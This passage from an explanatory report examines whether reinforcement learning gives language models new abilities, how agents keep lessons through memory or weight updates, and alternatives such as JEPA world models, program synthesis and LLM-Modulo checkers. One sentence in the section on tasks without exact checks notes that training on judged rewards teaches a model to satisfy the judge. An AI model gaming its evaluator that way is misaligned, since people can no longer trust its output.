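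Similarly, a chess player already knows every legal move and improves by choosing better ones. The distinction between "new" and "drawn out" reasoning is therefore not very useful for long tasks. Comparisons that allow 256 attempts at each competition problem may also understate what training can add on longer work, because those problems are short enough for a base model to solve by chance.

The calculation leaves out how the model would reach 95%. If it never completes the 50-step problem during training, it gets no reward for it, so it has to learn the decisions from shorter problems and apply them to the longer one. Zhao and colleagues used their letter puzzles to ask whether a model can do that.

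### Training with tools

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer in text alone. Yue and colleagues suggested that training an agent over many rounds of interaction might do more, because an environment can give the model information it didn't have.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that could use a search tool. They trained one version by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and another to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. Each version then had 64 attempts at each of 300 new problems, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt.

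Some of the questions need two linked searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, the agent has to find the director's name before searching for that person. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each version solved at least once.

| Type of problem | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
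| Two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On linked searches, the reinforcement-trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents new capabilities on such tasks.

The numbers are too small to support that firmly. The trained agent solved five linked questions that the base model missed, and the base model solved one that the trained agent missed. If each of those six questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, where the training made no overall difference, each model solved three that the other missed. The comparison with imitation is stronger, because the reinforcement-trained agent solved nine linked questions that the imitation-trained agent missed, while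 the reverse happened only once.

Zhai and colleagues found that training shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already used, and that the agent improved mainly in how it combined the information it gathered. It seems to have learned to choose better among familiar steps, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Other studies give a tool to both the base model and the trained one, which helps separate the effects of training and the tool. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) tested a base model and a reinforcement-trained model on AIME problems, each with text alone and with code. Code raised pass@k, so some of the improvement in tool-using agents comes from the tool itself. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) also found that code extended what models could solve, but made little difference in geometry.

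### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks language models start from the wrong place. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas people and animals learn to predict what will happen. He doesn't consider next-token prediction a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. A model that only imitates text also gets no feedback on whether acting on the text would have worked.

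Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, proposed an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, over long periods and in pursuit of lasting goals. Rewards would come from the consequences of an agent's actions instead of a person's opinion of those actions beforehand. For example, an agent's cake recipe would be rated by someone who had eaten the cake instead of someone who had only read the recipe.

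Reinforcement learning with tools already answers part of this objection. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training signal. One comes from the results of the agent's tool calls, such as whether its code runs, and the other from an evaluation of its output, such as a final answer or a plan. An agent that trains on the first kind has a goal, acts and learns from what actually happens, such as a program crash, though in a very limited environment.

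Other parts of the objection still apply. People choose the goals and write the programs that check for success. The practice environment usually resets after each attempt, so the agent's decisions in one attempt don't affect the next. The agent also normally stops learning from consequences when the developer releases the model.

Those who raise the objection also tend to understate the role of imitation. A network with random weights would produce gibberish, fail every attempt at a mathematics problem and get no useful signal from its rewards. Pretraining on human text supplies the first successes. Silver and Sutton's own example, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human proofs before it generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. If imitation gets a system to the point where it can learn from experience, starting with imitation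 need not limit what the system can eventually do.

### New mathematics

A correct proof of an open problem is strong evidence against the simplest version of the interpolation claim, because the model can't have copied it. The main exception is a problem already solved in a paper that few people noticed.

AI solved two of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set. That is only 3%, but no mathematician was known to have solved any of the 68. The success rate is meaningful because the list of problems and the budget were both fixed.

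In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

Even when a proof passes the computer's check, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that the result is new and interesting. We also can't tell from a collection of successes how often the model fails unless we know how many problems it tried.

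If a substantial share of these results hold up, it will be hard to argue that language models can only repeat what they have seen. Even if the model interpolated, in the sense of combining known techniques in a new way, much of human mathematics does the same, and interpolation is not much of a limitation if it can produce new theorems.

The manuscripts can't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because outsiders can't compare the unreleased model with its base model. They also leave part of Sutton's objection unanswered. In the same interview, he treated mathematics as closer to planning than to learning about the world, since the rules are known from the start and the hard part is working out their consequences. An agent in an unfamiliar office also has to discover the rules.

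### Where nothing checks the answer

Reinforcement learning also has its best signal in mathematics and programming, because a program can often check the answer exactly and with little compute. This could mean that models reason well only where such checks exist, or that these fields came first and the skills will spread to others.

So far there is only weak evidence that gains from training spread to other kinds of task. Zhai and colleagues' reinforcement-trained agent got better at some searches but no better at mathematics. The test was small, used a small model, and measured transfer to another subject with checkable answers. Jiang and colleagues warn that agents trained on the results of their tool calls may overfit to particular environments unless developers take care to prevent it.

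Work without such checks is a more relevant test. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, research agents were much better at engineering than at choosing what to investigate, and METR found that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. Neither study compared models before and after reinforcement learning, so training may have improved their judgement less than their programming, or not at all.

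Developers can also train models in fields without exact checks by rewarding answers that people or other models judge to be good. OpenAI's WebGPT used a version of this method in 2021, selecting answers with a network that predicted human preferences. But this method teaches the model to satisfy the judge. Although a program's tests can also be incomplete, a judge who can't tell a promising research idea from a merely plausible one will reward both.

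Some consequences are reliable but slow. A business plan eventually makes money or loses it, and other scientists eventually build on a paper or ignore it. An agent could in principle learn from such results, as Silver and Sutton hope. But a model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times in a day, while a business plan might take two years to produce a single reward, and it would be hard to tell which of the agent's many decisions led to it.

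## Can agents keep what they learn from experience?

Agents can keep what they learn if the harness saves it as text and retrieves it when it is relevant. In some tests on similar tasks, saved experience has raised success rates by 20 percentage points or more, though poorly chosen memories have also lowered success rates. Researchers can also store lessons in the model's weights, but so far they have done this mainly in small experiments, where new lessons gradually damage old ones.

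Suppose an assistant schedules meetings for an office with unwritten rules. The director accepts meetings before ten o'clock but always moves them later. The finance team can't meet in the last three days of the month. When two managers want the same slot, the one with an outside client gets it. A new human assistant would learn these rules within a few weeks from declined invitations and occasional complaints.

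Because the model's weights stay fixed, a correction that the director makes on Monday is gone on Tuesday unless the harness has saved it.

### The employee who improves

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that language models' inability to keep what they learn from experience is a fundamental obstacle to using them as employees. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and help with essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. He still hired people for the work because they got better at it. In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise.

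Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play, and the teacher revises the notes after each failure. No student would learn the instrument this way, because much of the skill can't be put into words.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint that October. According to Fortune (2025), he said agents lacked enough intelligence, the ability to handle images and sound well, computer use, and continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said, and he expected the problems to take about a decade to fix. The best agents now complete about nine in ten short computer tasks, so his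 point about computer use is largely out of date. His complaint about memory remains more accurate, at least for the model without its harness.

In June, Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. In December, he predicted that AI companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026. He expected it to be real progress but thought that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes him on the practice environments that companies build to teach models things like Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But the preparation could still be worthwhile, because a company could profit from trained skills for several years before something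 better replaced them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that reinforcement learning could resemble human learning more closely than Patel allowed. He thinks people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he sees both as differences of degree. He also doubts that the inability to learn on the job was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. The agents of 2025 couldn't match a programmer given three hours, and knowing more about a particular workplace doesn't help much when an agent lacks the basic skills for the task.

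In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz says an advantage of software is that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem stays solved. The same instructions will work in every later session and for any number of copies of the assistant. But in this case the person learned what works and gave it to the model as instructions.

### Keeping the whole record

The simplest way for an agent to keep what it learns is to leave every request and correction in its context window. Models can learn a good deal this way. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its first few suggestions were bad, but it began to make good ones after he had rewritten several paragraphs himself. Keeping a record of earlier reasoning also greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games.

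But the record keeps growing. If the assistant's work produces 20,000 tokens a day, it fills a million-token window in 50 working days. Long before that, the model has to process hundreds of thousands of mostly irrelevant tokens for each new request.

Compaction keeps the record short but can lose details that matter later. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary omitted the reason for it. Similarly, the scheduling assistant might accurately record "No meetings with Dana on Thursdays" but leave out that Dana is taking a course until March. It would then keep avoiding Thursdays in April.

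Developers can train a model to write better summaries. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems such as Mem1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent to keep a compact memory as it works. The reward comes from the training tasks, so the model may learn to discard details that matter only in a particular office.

### Notes, retrieval and stored skills

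A harness can instead save information outside the context window and retrieve a small part of it for each task. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve over time, divides such a memory into three parts. For the scheduling assistant, they might contain:

- **episodes:** on 3 March, the director moved a 9:00 budget meeting to 10:30
- **facts and preferences:** finance can't meet in the last three days of the month
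- **procedures:** to move a client meeting, check the client's time zone, hold two slots, and ask the client before telling colleagues

The hard part is finding the right entry. A request to "set up a review with the auditors on the 30th" doesn't mention finance, so a search for similar text may miss the relevant rule. A person who knew the rule would probably remember it without searching.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AEL*, rank the entries in an agent's memory by the formula

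relevance = match × (0.5 + 0.5q) × (0.3 + 0.7e^(−0.01Δ)) × b

Here q is the entry's quality from 0 to 1, Δ is the number of tasks since the agent saved it, and b is 1 for a single episode and 1.2 for a general pattern. If two entries match a request equally well and both have a quality of 1, a pattern saved 100 tasks ago gets a weight of about 0.67, while an episode from the previous task gets 0.99. The record of one morning when the director happened to keep a nine o'clock meeting could therefore outrank a habit that the assistant noted months before. A formula that favoured old entries would instead rank an outdated rule above its replacement.

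AEL learns which of several retrieval strategies to use, because no single one suits every case. The strategies range from retrieving nothing to searching the memory aggressively. The harness records how well each has worked and chooses the promising ones more often. Periodically, a language model reviews recent failures, suggests a cause and may write a new strategy.

In one run on a share-trading task, the agent did badly when the market fell. The review concluded that memories from rising markets were misleading the agent, and later added a strategy that retrieved only memories from similar conditions. The average reward then rose from 0.19 to 0.38. An office assistant would need a similar strategy after a reorganisation, when many of its notes would be about people who had changed jobs.

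### The same agent with and without experience

In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents through series of tasks with and without a memory that carried over between tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-6 Luna completed. G-Memory, an existing system, stores past attempts and rules derived from them, and always retrieves them the same way. MemCon, the researchers' own method, uses the same store but learns when and how much to retrieve.

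| Benchmark | No memory | G-Memory | MemCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 69.4 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 68.0 | 73.0 | 88.0 |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 72.0 | 83.0 | 96.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 78.5 | 76.5 | 82.0 |
| WebWalkerQA (finding facts on websites) | 21.0 | 22.0 | 25.5 |
| GAIA (mixed assistant tasks) | 32.1 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.9 | 69.3 |

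Memory helped most where the tasks were alike. ALFWorld has only six types of task, such as heating an object or putting two objects somewhere. MemCon can take the steps from a successful attempt, replace "shelf 3" with "shelf" and offer the result as a plan for the next task of that type. Trivia questions have much less in common, so remembering one helps little with another.

Irrelevant memories can also hurt performance. In a different harness, G-Memory lowered the same model's GAIA score from 29.7% to 18.8%, which is 18 fewer correct answers out of 165. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. MemCon's 1.2-point lead over no memory on GAIA amounts to two questions.

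To choose a memory action, such as a shallow search, a deep search or none, MemCon picks the one with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Q is the action's estimated reward in the current situation, N is the number of decisions made in that situation, n is the number of times MemCon has tried this action there, and c is a constant. The second term raises the scores of actions MemCon has rarely tried. With c = 1.4 and N = 100, an action tried 4 times gets a bonus of 1.50, while one tried 60 times gets 0.39. After each task, success raises the estimates and failure lowers them. The language model's weights never change, so part of what the system learns is stored in this small table of numbers.

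The researchers also followed agents through 400 tasks to see whether they kept improving. The table shows the percentage of tasks they completed in each block. "Maintenance" means merging and deleting old memories.

| Tasks | Fixed retrieval | MemCon, no maintenance | MemCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 44 | 47 | 46 |
| 101–200 | 48 | 55 | 56 |
| 201–300 | 47 | 57 | 61 |
| 301–400 | 45 | 56 | 64 |

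The agent with fixed retrieval did about as well at the end as at the start, despite having far more experience to draw on. Without maintenance, MemCon stopped improving after about 200 tasks. An agent evidently needs to organise its records as well as keep them. However, this can use more tokens. With the older GPT-4.1-mini, one harness used an average of 36,000 input tokens per task with MemCon and 29,000 with no memory.

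AEL's test on support tickets more closely resembles learning an office's customs. The agent sends each ticket to one of eight destinations, and partway through the series the tickets switch from explicit error logs to shorthand. Averaged over five runs of 160 tickets, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose correctly 51.2% of the time without memory, 71.1% with memory and a learned choice of retrieval strategy, and 84.0% with the periodic reviews added. However, a language model generated the tickets, and the agent received a score after every one. The scheduling assistant would rarely get such clear feedback, since a colleague may attend a badly timed meeting without complaining.

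The trading results were weaker. The agent's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 1.35 without memory and 2.13 with AEL, but the five runs varied so much that chance could plausibly explain the difference (p = 0.18). Adding a component that extracted reusable skills lowered the ratio to 1.02, which Xu and colleagues attribute to lessons that fitted only the market conditions in training.

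Memory also can't make up for poor control of an agent's actions. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) tested an agent on ScienceWorld and found that remembering past episodes helped only modestly by itself. A component that checked and controlled its actions helped more, and the two worked best together.

### Training on the task at hand

Test-time training, the method behind the best entry in ARC Prize's 2024 competition, stores what the model learns in its weights only for a short time. The software makes variations of the few examples it has to get enough training material. In a grid puzzle, rotating or reflecting a grid gives a new example of the same rule.

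Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, taught a model to choose the variations and training settings for itself. Their method, SEAL, rewards choices that lead to a correct answer after the training. Using Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, they tried five sets of choices on each of eight held-out puzzles:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Examples in the context window, no training | 0% |
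| Model's own training choices, before SEAL | 20% |
| Model's own training choices, after SEAL | 72.5% |
| Best settings designed by people | 100% |

The improvement is large, but the researchers had selected puzzles that this small model could solve with the right settings, so the 72.5% result is weak evidence of how well it would do on harder ones.

The scheduling assistant could use the same idea by training briefly on recent invitations and replies before each request. Every request would then need extra computation. Useful variations of the training examples would also be harder to make than with grids, because reflecting a grid preserves its rule, while moving a meeting from Tuesday to the last day of the month may break a scheduling rule. If the software discards the new weights after each request, the assistant also loses what it learned.

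### Lasting changes to the weights

To keep a lesson permanently, the software can save the changed weights. It usually trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original alone. In the common method called LoRA, a table of weights W becomes

W + BA

where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With B only 16 columns wide and A only 16 rows high, the addition has about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. A provider could store a separate addition for each office.

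SEAL used LoRA to teach facts to Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote a list of implications for each short passage, was fine-tuned on that list, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning trained the model to write the kinds of list that led to better answers.

| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% |
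| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Implications written after SEAL training | 47.0% |

Training on the passage itself achieved almost nothing. By analogy, training the assistant on the sentence "finance can't meet in the last three days of the month" might teach it little, while training on consequences such as "don't book the audit review on the 30th" could work better. But the researchers had chosen passages that the model could fully understand in its context window, and for facts like these, a saved note would probably be more reliable than a change to the weights.

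SEAL is also slow, because testing each set of implications takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of training with 50 passages and five attempts at each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time. SEAL also needs questions with known answers, which usually don't exist for subjects like the customs of an office.

The most serious problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so an adjustment that improves one can weaken others. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined. It didn't collapse completely, even though they had not built in any protection against forgetting.

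*STABLE* (2025) adds such protection by checking each SEAL update for damage before accepting it, and weakening or rejecting harmful ones. A strict check protects what the assistant already knows, but it may reject the new rule the assistant needs to learn.

Google researchers propose a deeper change in *Nested Learning* (2025). A standard model keeps short-term information in its context window and everything else in its weights, with nothing in between. Their design, Hope, has a range of memories that update at different rates, and it learns how to modify itself. An assistant built this way might adjust quickly to this week's absences and slowly to the director's habits. The researchers report promising results on benchmarks for language modelling, absorbing new knowledge and continual learning, but these don't test months of work in one job.

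Frequent further training is a less elegant approach, but it may be available sooner. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, replied to Patel's June essay that developers could train models further on recent work every week, and eventually every day. He estimated a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028.

### Does a notebook count as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues scored both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of ten for storing new long-term memories. Their sample questions include naming a person the system met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. The scores date from 2025 and don't describe today's agents, many of which save notes.

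The researchers call long contexts and search tools "capability contortions", and their objection also applies to agents that keep notes. Long contexts are expensive and won't scale to weeks of accumulated experience. Retrieval can find a fact in a database, but the researchers don't consider that a substitute for a memory that develops through experience. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) criticizes their scoring but agrees that models use these methods to "fake persistence".

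The natural reply is that people use notes too, and checking a patient's file doesn't mean a doctor has no memory. A saved file is better than human memory for several of the sample questions, such as recalling a shopping list.

But notes work for people partly because people remember much else. A human assistant who reads "check with Sam first" knows who Sam is, what went wrong last time and when the advice doesn't apply. Zweiger and colleagues compare SEAL to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The student benefits from having the notes, but also learns by writing them and can often answer the questions without them. A model with fixed weights benefits only from having the notes.

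Notes are therefore a good substitute for memory when a lesson can be stated briefly and found easily when needed. The finance rule meets both conditions, but a sense of which colleagues will be annoyed by a late change may meet neither. Patel's saxophone example is persuasive for physical skills, but much office work already happens in text, so it's unclear how much of that work notes could cover.

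### Telling stored text from acquired skill

If an agent's weights are fixed, deleting its notes will return it to its original performance. This shows where the information was stored, but not whether the agent had learned to use it well. A better experiment would measure what the agent can do with its experience in situations that its notes don't describe.

Several copies of an assistant could handle the same 300 requests in a simulated office, with realistic feedback such as declined invitations. One copy would keep nothing, another would search a raw record, a third would write its own notes, and a fourth would update its weights. A fifth would start with a complete list of the rules written by a person. All of them would then take the same tests:

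| Test | Result expected from stored text alone | Result expected from a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Requests similar to earlier ones | Better than a new copy | Better than a new copy |
| Old rules in unfamiliar situations | Better only if the search finds the right entry | Better than a new copy |
| A rule that changes without notice | Follows the old rule for a long time | Adjusts after a few refusals |
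| A second office with different rules | No better than a new copy | Learns the rules with fewer mistakes |

The second office is the most informative test, because the facts from the first are useless there. If a new copy makes m₀ mistakes before it schedules reliably and an experienced one makes m, the benefit of experience is

1 − m/m₀

With 40 mistakes for the new copy and 10 for the experienced one, the benefit is 75%. Comparing these results with those of the copy given the written list helps interpret this figure, because that copy has all of the first office's rules but has never had to discover any.

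An agent with fixed weights could still pass if it had written advice that would help in any office, such as "in a new office, find out early who moves their meetings". Then the text would contain a skill, and Patel's objection would be much weaker. If only the copy with updated weights improved, that would be evidence that some lessons are lost when written down.

The published tests cover only part of this. Most of MemCon's gains came on tasks similar to earlier ones, as in the first row, and AEL's tickets included changes like those in the third row. A full experiment should also give human assistants the same requests, with and without their notebooks, because Patel's standard is what an employee would know after six months.

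## What do critics propose instead, and does it do better?

On puzzles that allow a direct comparison, the alternatives to language models score far below the best language models, though some cost almost nothing to run. Researchers have mostly tested LeCun's robot planners against one another, so it is hard to say how they compare with language model agents. A third proposal combines a language model with software that checks its work exactly, and many agents already do something similar.

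### Predicting consequences instead of text

Yann LeCun thinks language models can't reliably predict what an action will do in the physical world. He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which learns to predict an abstract description of what comes next. In a film of a ball rolling past a tree, for example, a system that predicts every pixel has to guess how each leaf will flutter. A JEPA can leave the leaves out of its description and still predict the ball's path.

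Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system at Meta on more than a million hours of video. A network called the encoder, E, turns patches of video into lists of numbers, known as representations. The software hides part of each clip, and a second network, P, predicts the representation of the hidden part y from the visible part x. Leaving out some details, training minimises the difference

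| P(E(x)) − E′(y) |

where E′ is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of E. This precaution stops the encoder from giving every clip the same representation, which would make the predictions perfect but useless.

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, along with a record of the arms' movements. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how the scene's representation will change if the arm moves in a particular way. To plan, it looks for the actions a that minimise the distance

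‖ẑ(a) − g‖

between the predicted result ẑ(a) and the representation g of a picture of the goal. The arm makes a move, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. According to *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), it completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects. But the laboratories were controlled settings, and people supplied the intermediate goals. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC planned each action in about 16 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes for a system that generates full images.

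LeCun's programme still uses transformers for every network in V-JEPA 2. The robot version predicts one frame after another, so its errors can build up over a long plan. LeCun finds the same fault in language models.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, stacks several JEPAs to try to reduce this problem. Each level's steps are twice as long as those of the level below, so a route of 32 steps at the bottom level needs eight at the third. The top level plans towards the final goal. Its first predicted state becomes the goal for the level below, and the bottom level chooses the movements.

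Their clearest result comes from a simulated four-legged robot crossing a maze. The robot succeeded 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two and 73% with three. The higher levels retained the robot's position but not the details of its legs, which suits route planning. A fourth level lowered success to 63%. In a block-pushing task, even three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

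Later work changes how the planner uses these models. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) points out that the search takes a lot of computation and that a bad goal at a high level causes errors at every level below it. Both *WARP-JEPA* and *CriticJEPA* (2026) train separate networks to propose plans and use the world model to evaluate them.

Another addition lets a world model adapt to a hidden condition without retraining. HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* gives the example of a boat crossing a river with a hidden current. The model predicts where the boat will end up after steering left, but it lands two metres further downstream. To estimate what steering right would have done, the software shifts the model's prediction for steering right two metres downstream. This simple form of adaptation works over short intervals, when the effects of the current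 and the steering roughly add together.

None of this is evidence that a JEPA would do better than an agent at office work. Zhang and colleagues compare H-JEPA only with other planners of the same general type, mostly in simulation. A system that plans towards a picture of a goal also has no obvious way to follow a written expenses policy.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is pursuing the idea at a company called AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games don't seem to have changed his mind, since he repeated his criticism at a computer vision conference in September 2026. etailment's *LLMs sind keine AGI* (2026) reports that he defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems. By that definition, Astra's results should count as some evidence of intelligence, because the games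 were new to it.

He would probably reply that such games are too predictable. In October, The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reported his view that language models do well at coding and mathematics because the sequences are predictable, while most information in the real world is not. He pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. These are good examples of physical abilities that AI still lacks, but his own systems don't have them yet either. They are also weak evidence about work done entirely on a computer.

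### Searching for short programs

Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. As Afifi-Sabet explains, he meant that language models were taking funding from other approaches. He favoured program synthesis, in which software searches for a short program that explains a few examples.

A short program is more likely to capture the real rule, since a long one can simply list the answers. One way to make this precise is to choose the program with the lowest total of

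length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

Suppose a puzzle shows three output grids of 100 cells each, in ten colours. Listing every cell takes about 1,000 bits. A 10-bit program that reflects each grid might get one cell wrong, and correcting it takes about 12 bits, for a total of 22. A 15-bit program that gets every cell right is the better explanation because it needs no corrections, even though the program itself is longer.

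The hard part is finding that program. With 50 basic operations, there are about 15.6 billion possible six-operation programs. Narrowing each choice to the five most promising operations would leave only 15,625.

Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, argued that deep learning alone was not enough to beat the benchmark. A neural network can instead guide the search for programs. The Decoder says Chollet's design works like a programmer, adding useful abstractions to a library as it solves problems and reusing them later. His lab, Ndea, is trying to build it.

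Case and Danger tested how well such a search works without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, keeps a varied set of candidate programs, alters them and favours those that best compress the examples. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search using basic ideas such as movement and counting. AlexNot solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24.0%. The combination scored 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the two methods don't solve all the same puzzles.

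A small model from the technology company Cognizant is often better value than a large one on the older puzzles. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that Cognizant's researchers wanted to train a network to guide an evolutionary search. The search disappointed them, but the transformer they had built to supply candidate answers did well. It has 75 million weights and writes the answer grid directly, one cell at a time, so it is not an example of program synthesis. Training and testing took a little over four hours on a single chip.

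| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | – | 13.3% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | – | 31.5% |
| Cognizant, one model | about 76% | about 17% |
| Cognizant, eight models | about 80% | about 22% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The last row comes from ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026. The systems did not all attempt the same puzzles, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large on ARC-AGI-2.

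The small systems also had help from their designers. Cognizant gave its model the coordinates of every cell and trained it only on ARC material, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not the puzzles' answers. AlexNot's pattern detectors contain human knowledge about what tends to matter in a grid. Both systems were built for this benchmark, although Case and Danger made a second version of AlexNot that recovers known equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. By Chollet's standard, knowledge that designers build in shouldn't count towards a system's intelligence.

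Language models can write the programs too, with mixed results. Trelis spent three months on this approach and scored 1.67% on ARC-AGI-2 (*Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*). Berman did better by having a model write its rules in English instead of Python (*How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*). The model proposed 30 sets of instructions, and the software then had it revise and combine the best ones, up to 40 attempts. Some rules may be easier to state in ordinary language than in code.

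Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches up to February 2026 in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. Scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whether the method used program synthesis, neural networks or both. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits on the methods' ability to combine rules. GPT-6.2's score falls by less than three percentage points, so the limit was evidently not fundamental for language models, unless practice on similar puzzles explains the smaller drop.

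Chollet's view began to change within months of his remark about OpenAI. In December 2024, he credited the reasoning model o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He later treated chain-of-thought reasoning and program synthesis as two ways for a system to adapt to a task while working on it.

Summify's *François Chollet* reports that, in an interview about ARC-AGI-3, Chollet called the focus on scaling language models possibly suboptimal and program synthesis more efficient. That is milder than calling language models a dead end. After the Astra results, he reviewed the ARC Prize announcement that credited the model with progress towards generalization. His co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

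### A proposer and a checker

Gary Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks need to be joined to symbolic systems, which store facts and rules explicitly. In one of his examples, a network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which always end in 0. Given an odd number, the network tends to end its copy in 0. The one-line program `output = input` works for any number because it applies a rule to a variable.

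The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has a more specific design, called LLM-Modulo, which he and his colleagues set out in 2024. They argued that language models can't plan reliably by themselves but are good at suggesting plans. In their design:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. Outside checkers test it. An exact program might confirm that every step is possible and that the plan stays within budget, while a less formal checker judges its style.
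3. The software sends any objections back to the model, which tries again.
4. The loop ends when the plan passes every required check or the attempts run out.

If each proposed plan independently has a 10% chance of being correct, the pass@k formula gives a 79% chance that at least one of 15 attempts is correct. A checker that never makes a mistake would identify any correct plan, so the user would not have to recognise it.

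A checker that sometimes accepts bad plans is much less useful. If it accepts every correct plan and a share f of the incorrect ones, the chance that an accepted plan is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p still at 10%, accepting 1% of incorrect plans makes this 92%, and accepting 10% of them makes it only 53%.

The design also works only if the model sometimes proposes a correct solution. In Kambhampati's tests with GPT-4, an exact checker helped greatly with puzzles about stacking blocks. It helped far less when the puzzles disguised the names of the objects and actions, because GPT-4 rarely found a plan that could pass. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result may not hold for current agents, but it illustrates how the design depends on the model.

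Besides accepting or rejecting an answer, a checker can help locate the error. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* connects a language model to an interpreter for Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of facts and rules. The interpreter traces how a candidate program reached its answer, so the model can find the faulty rule.

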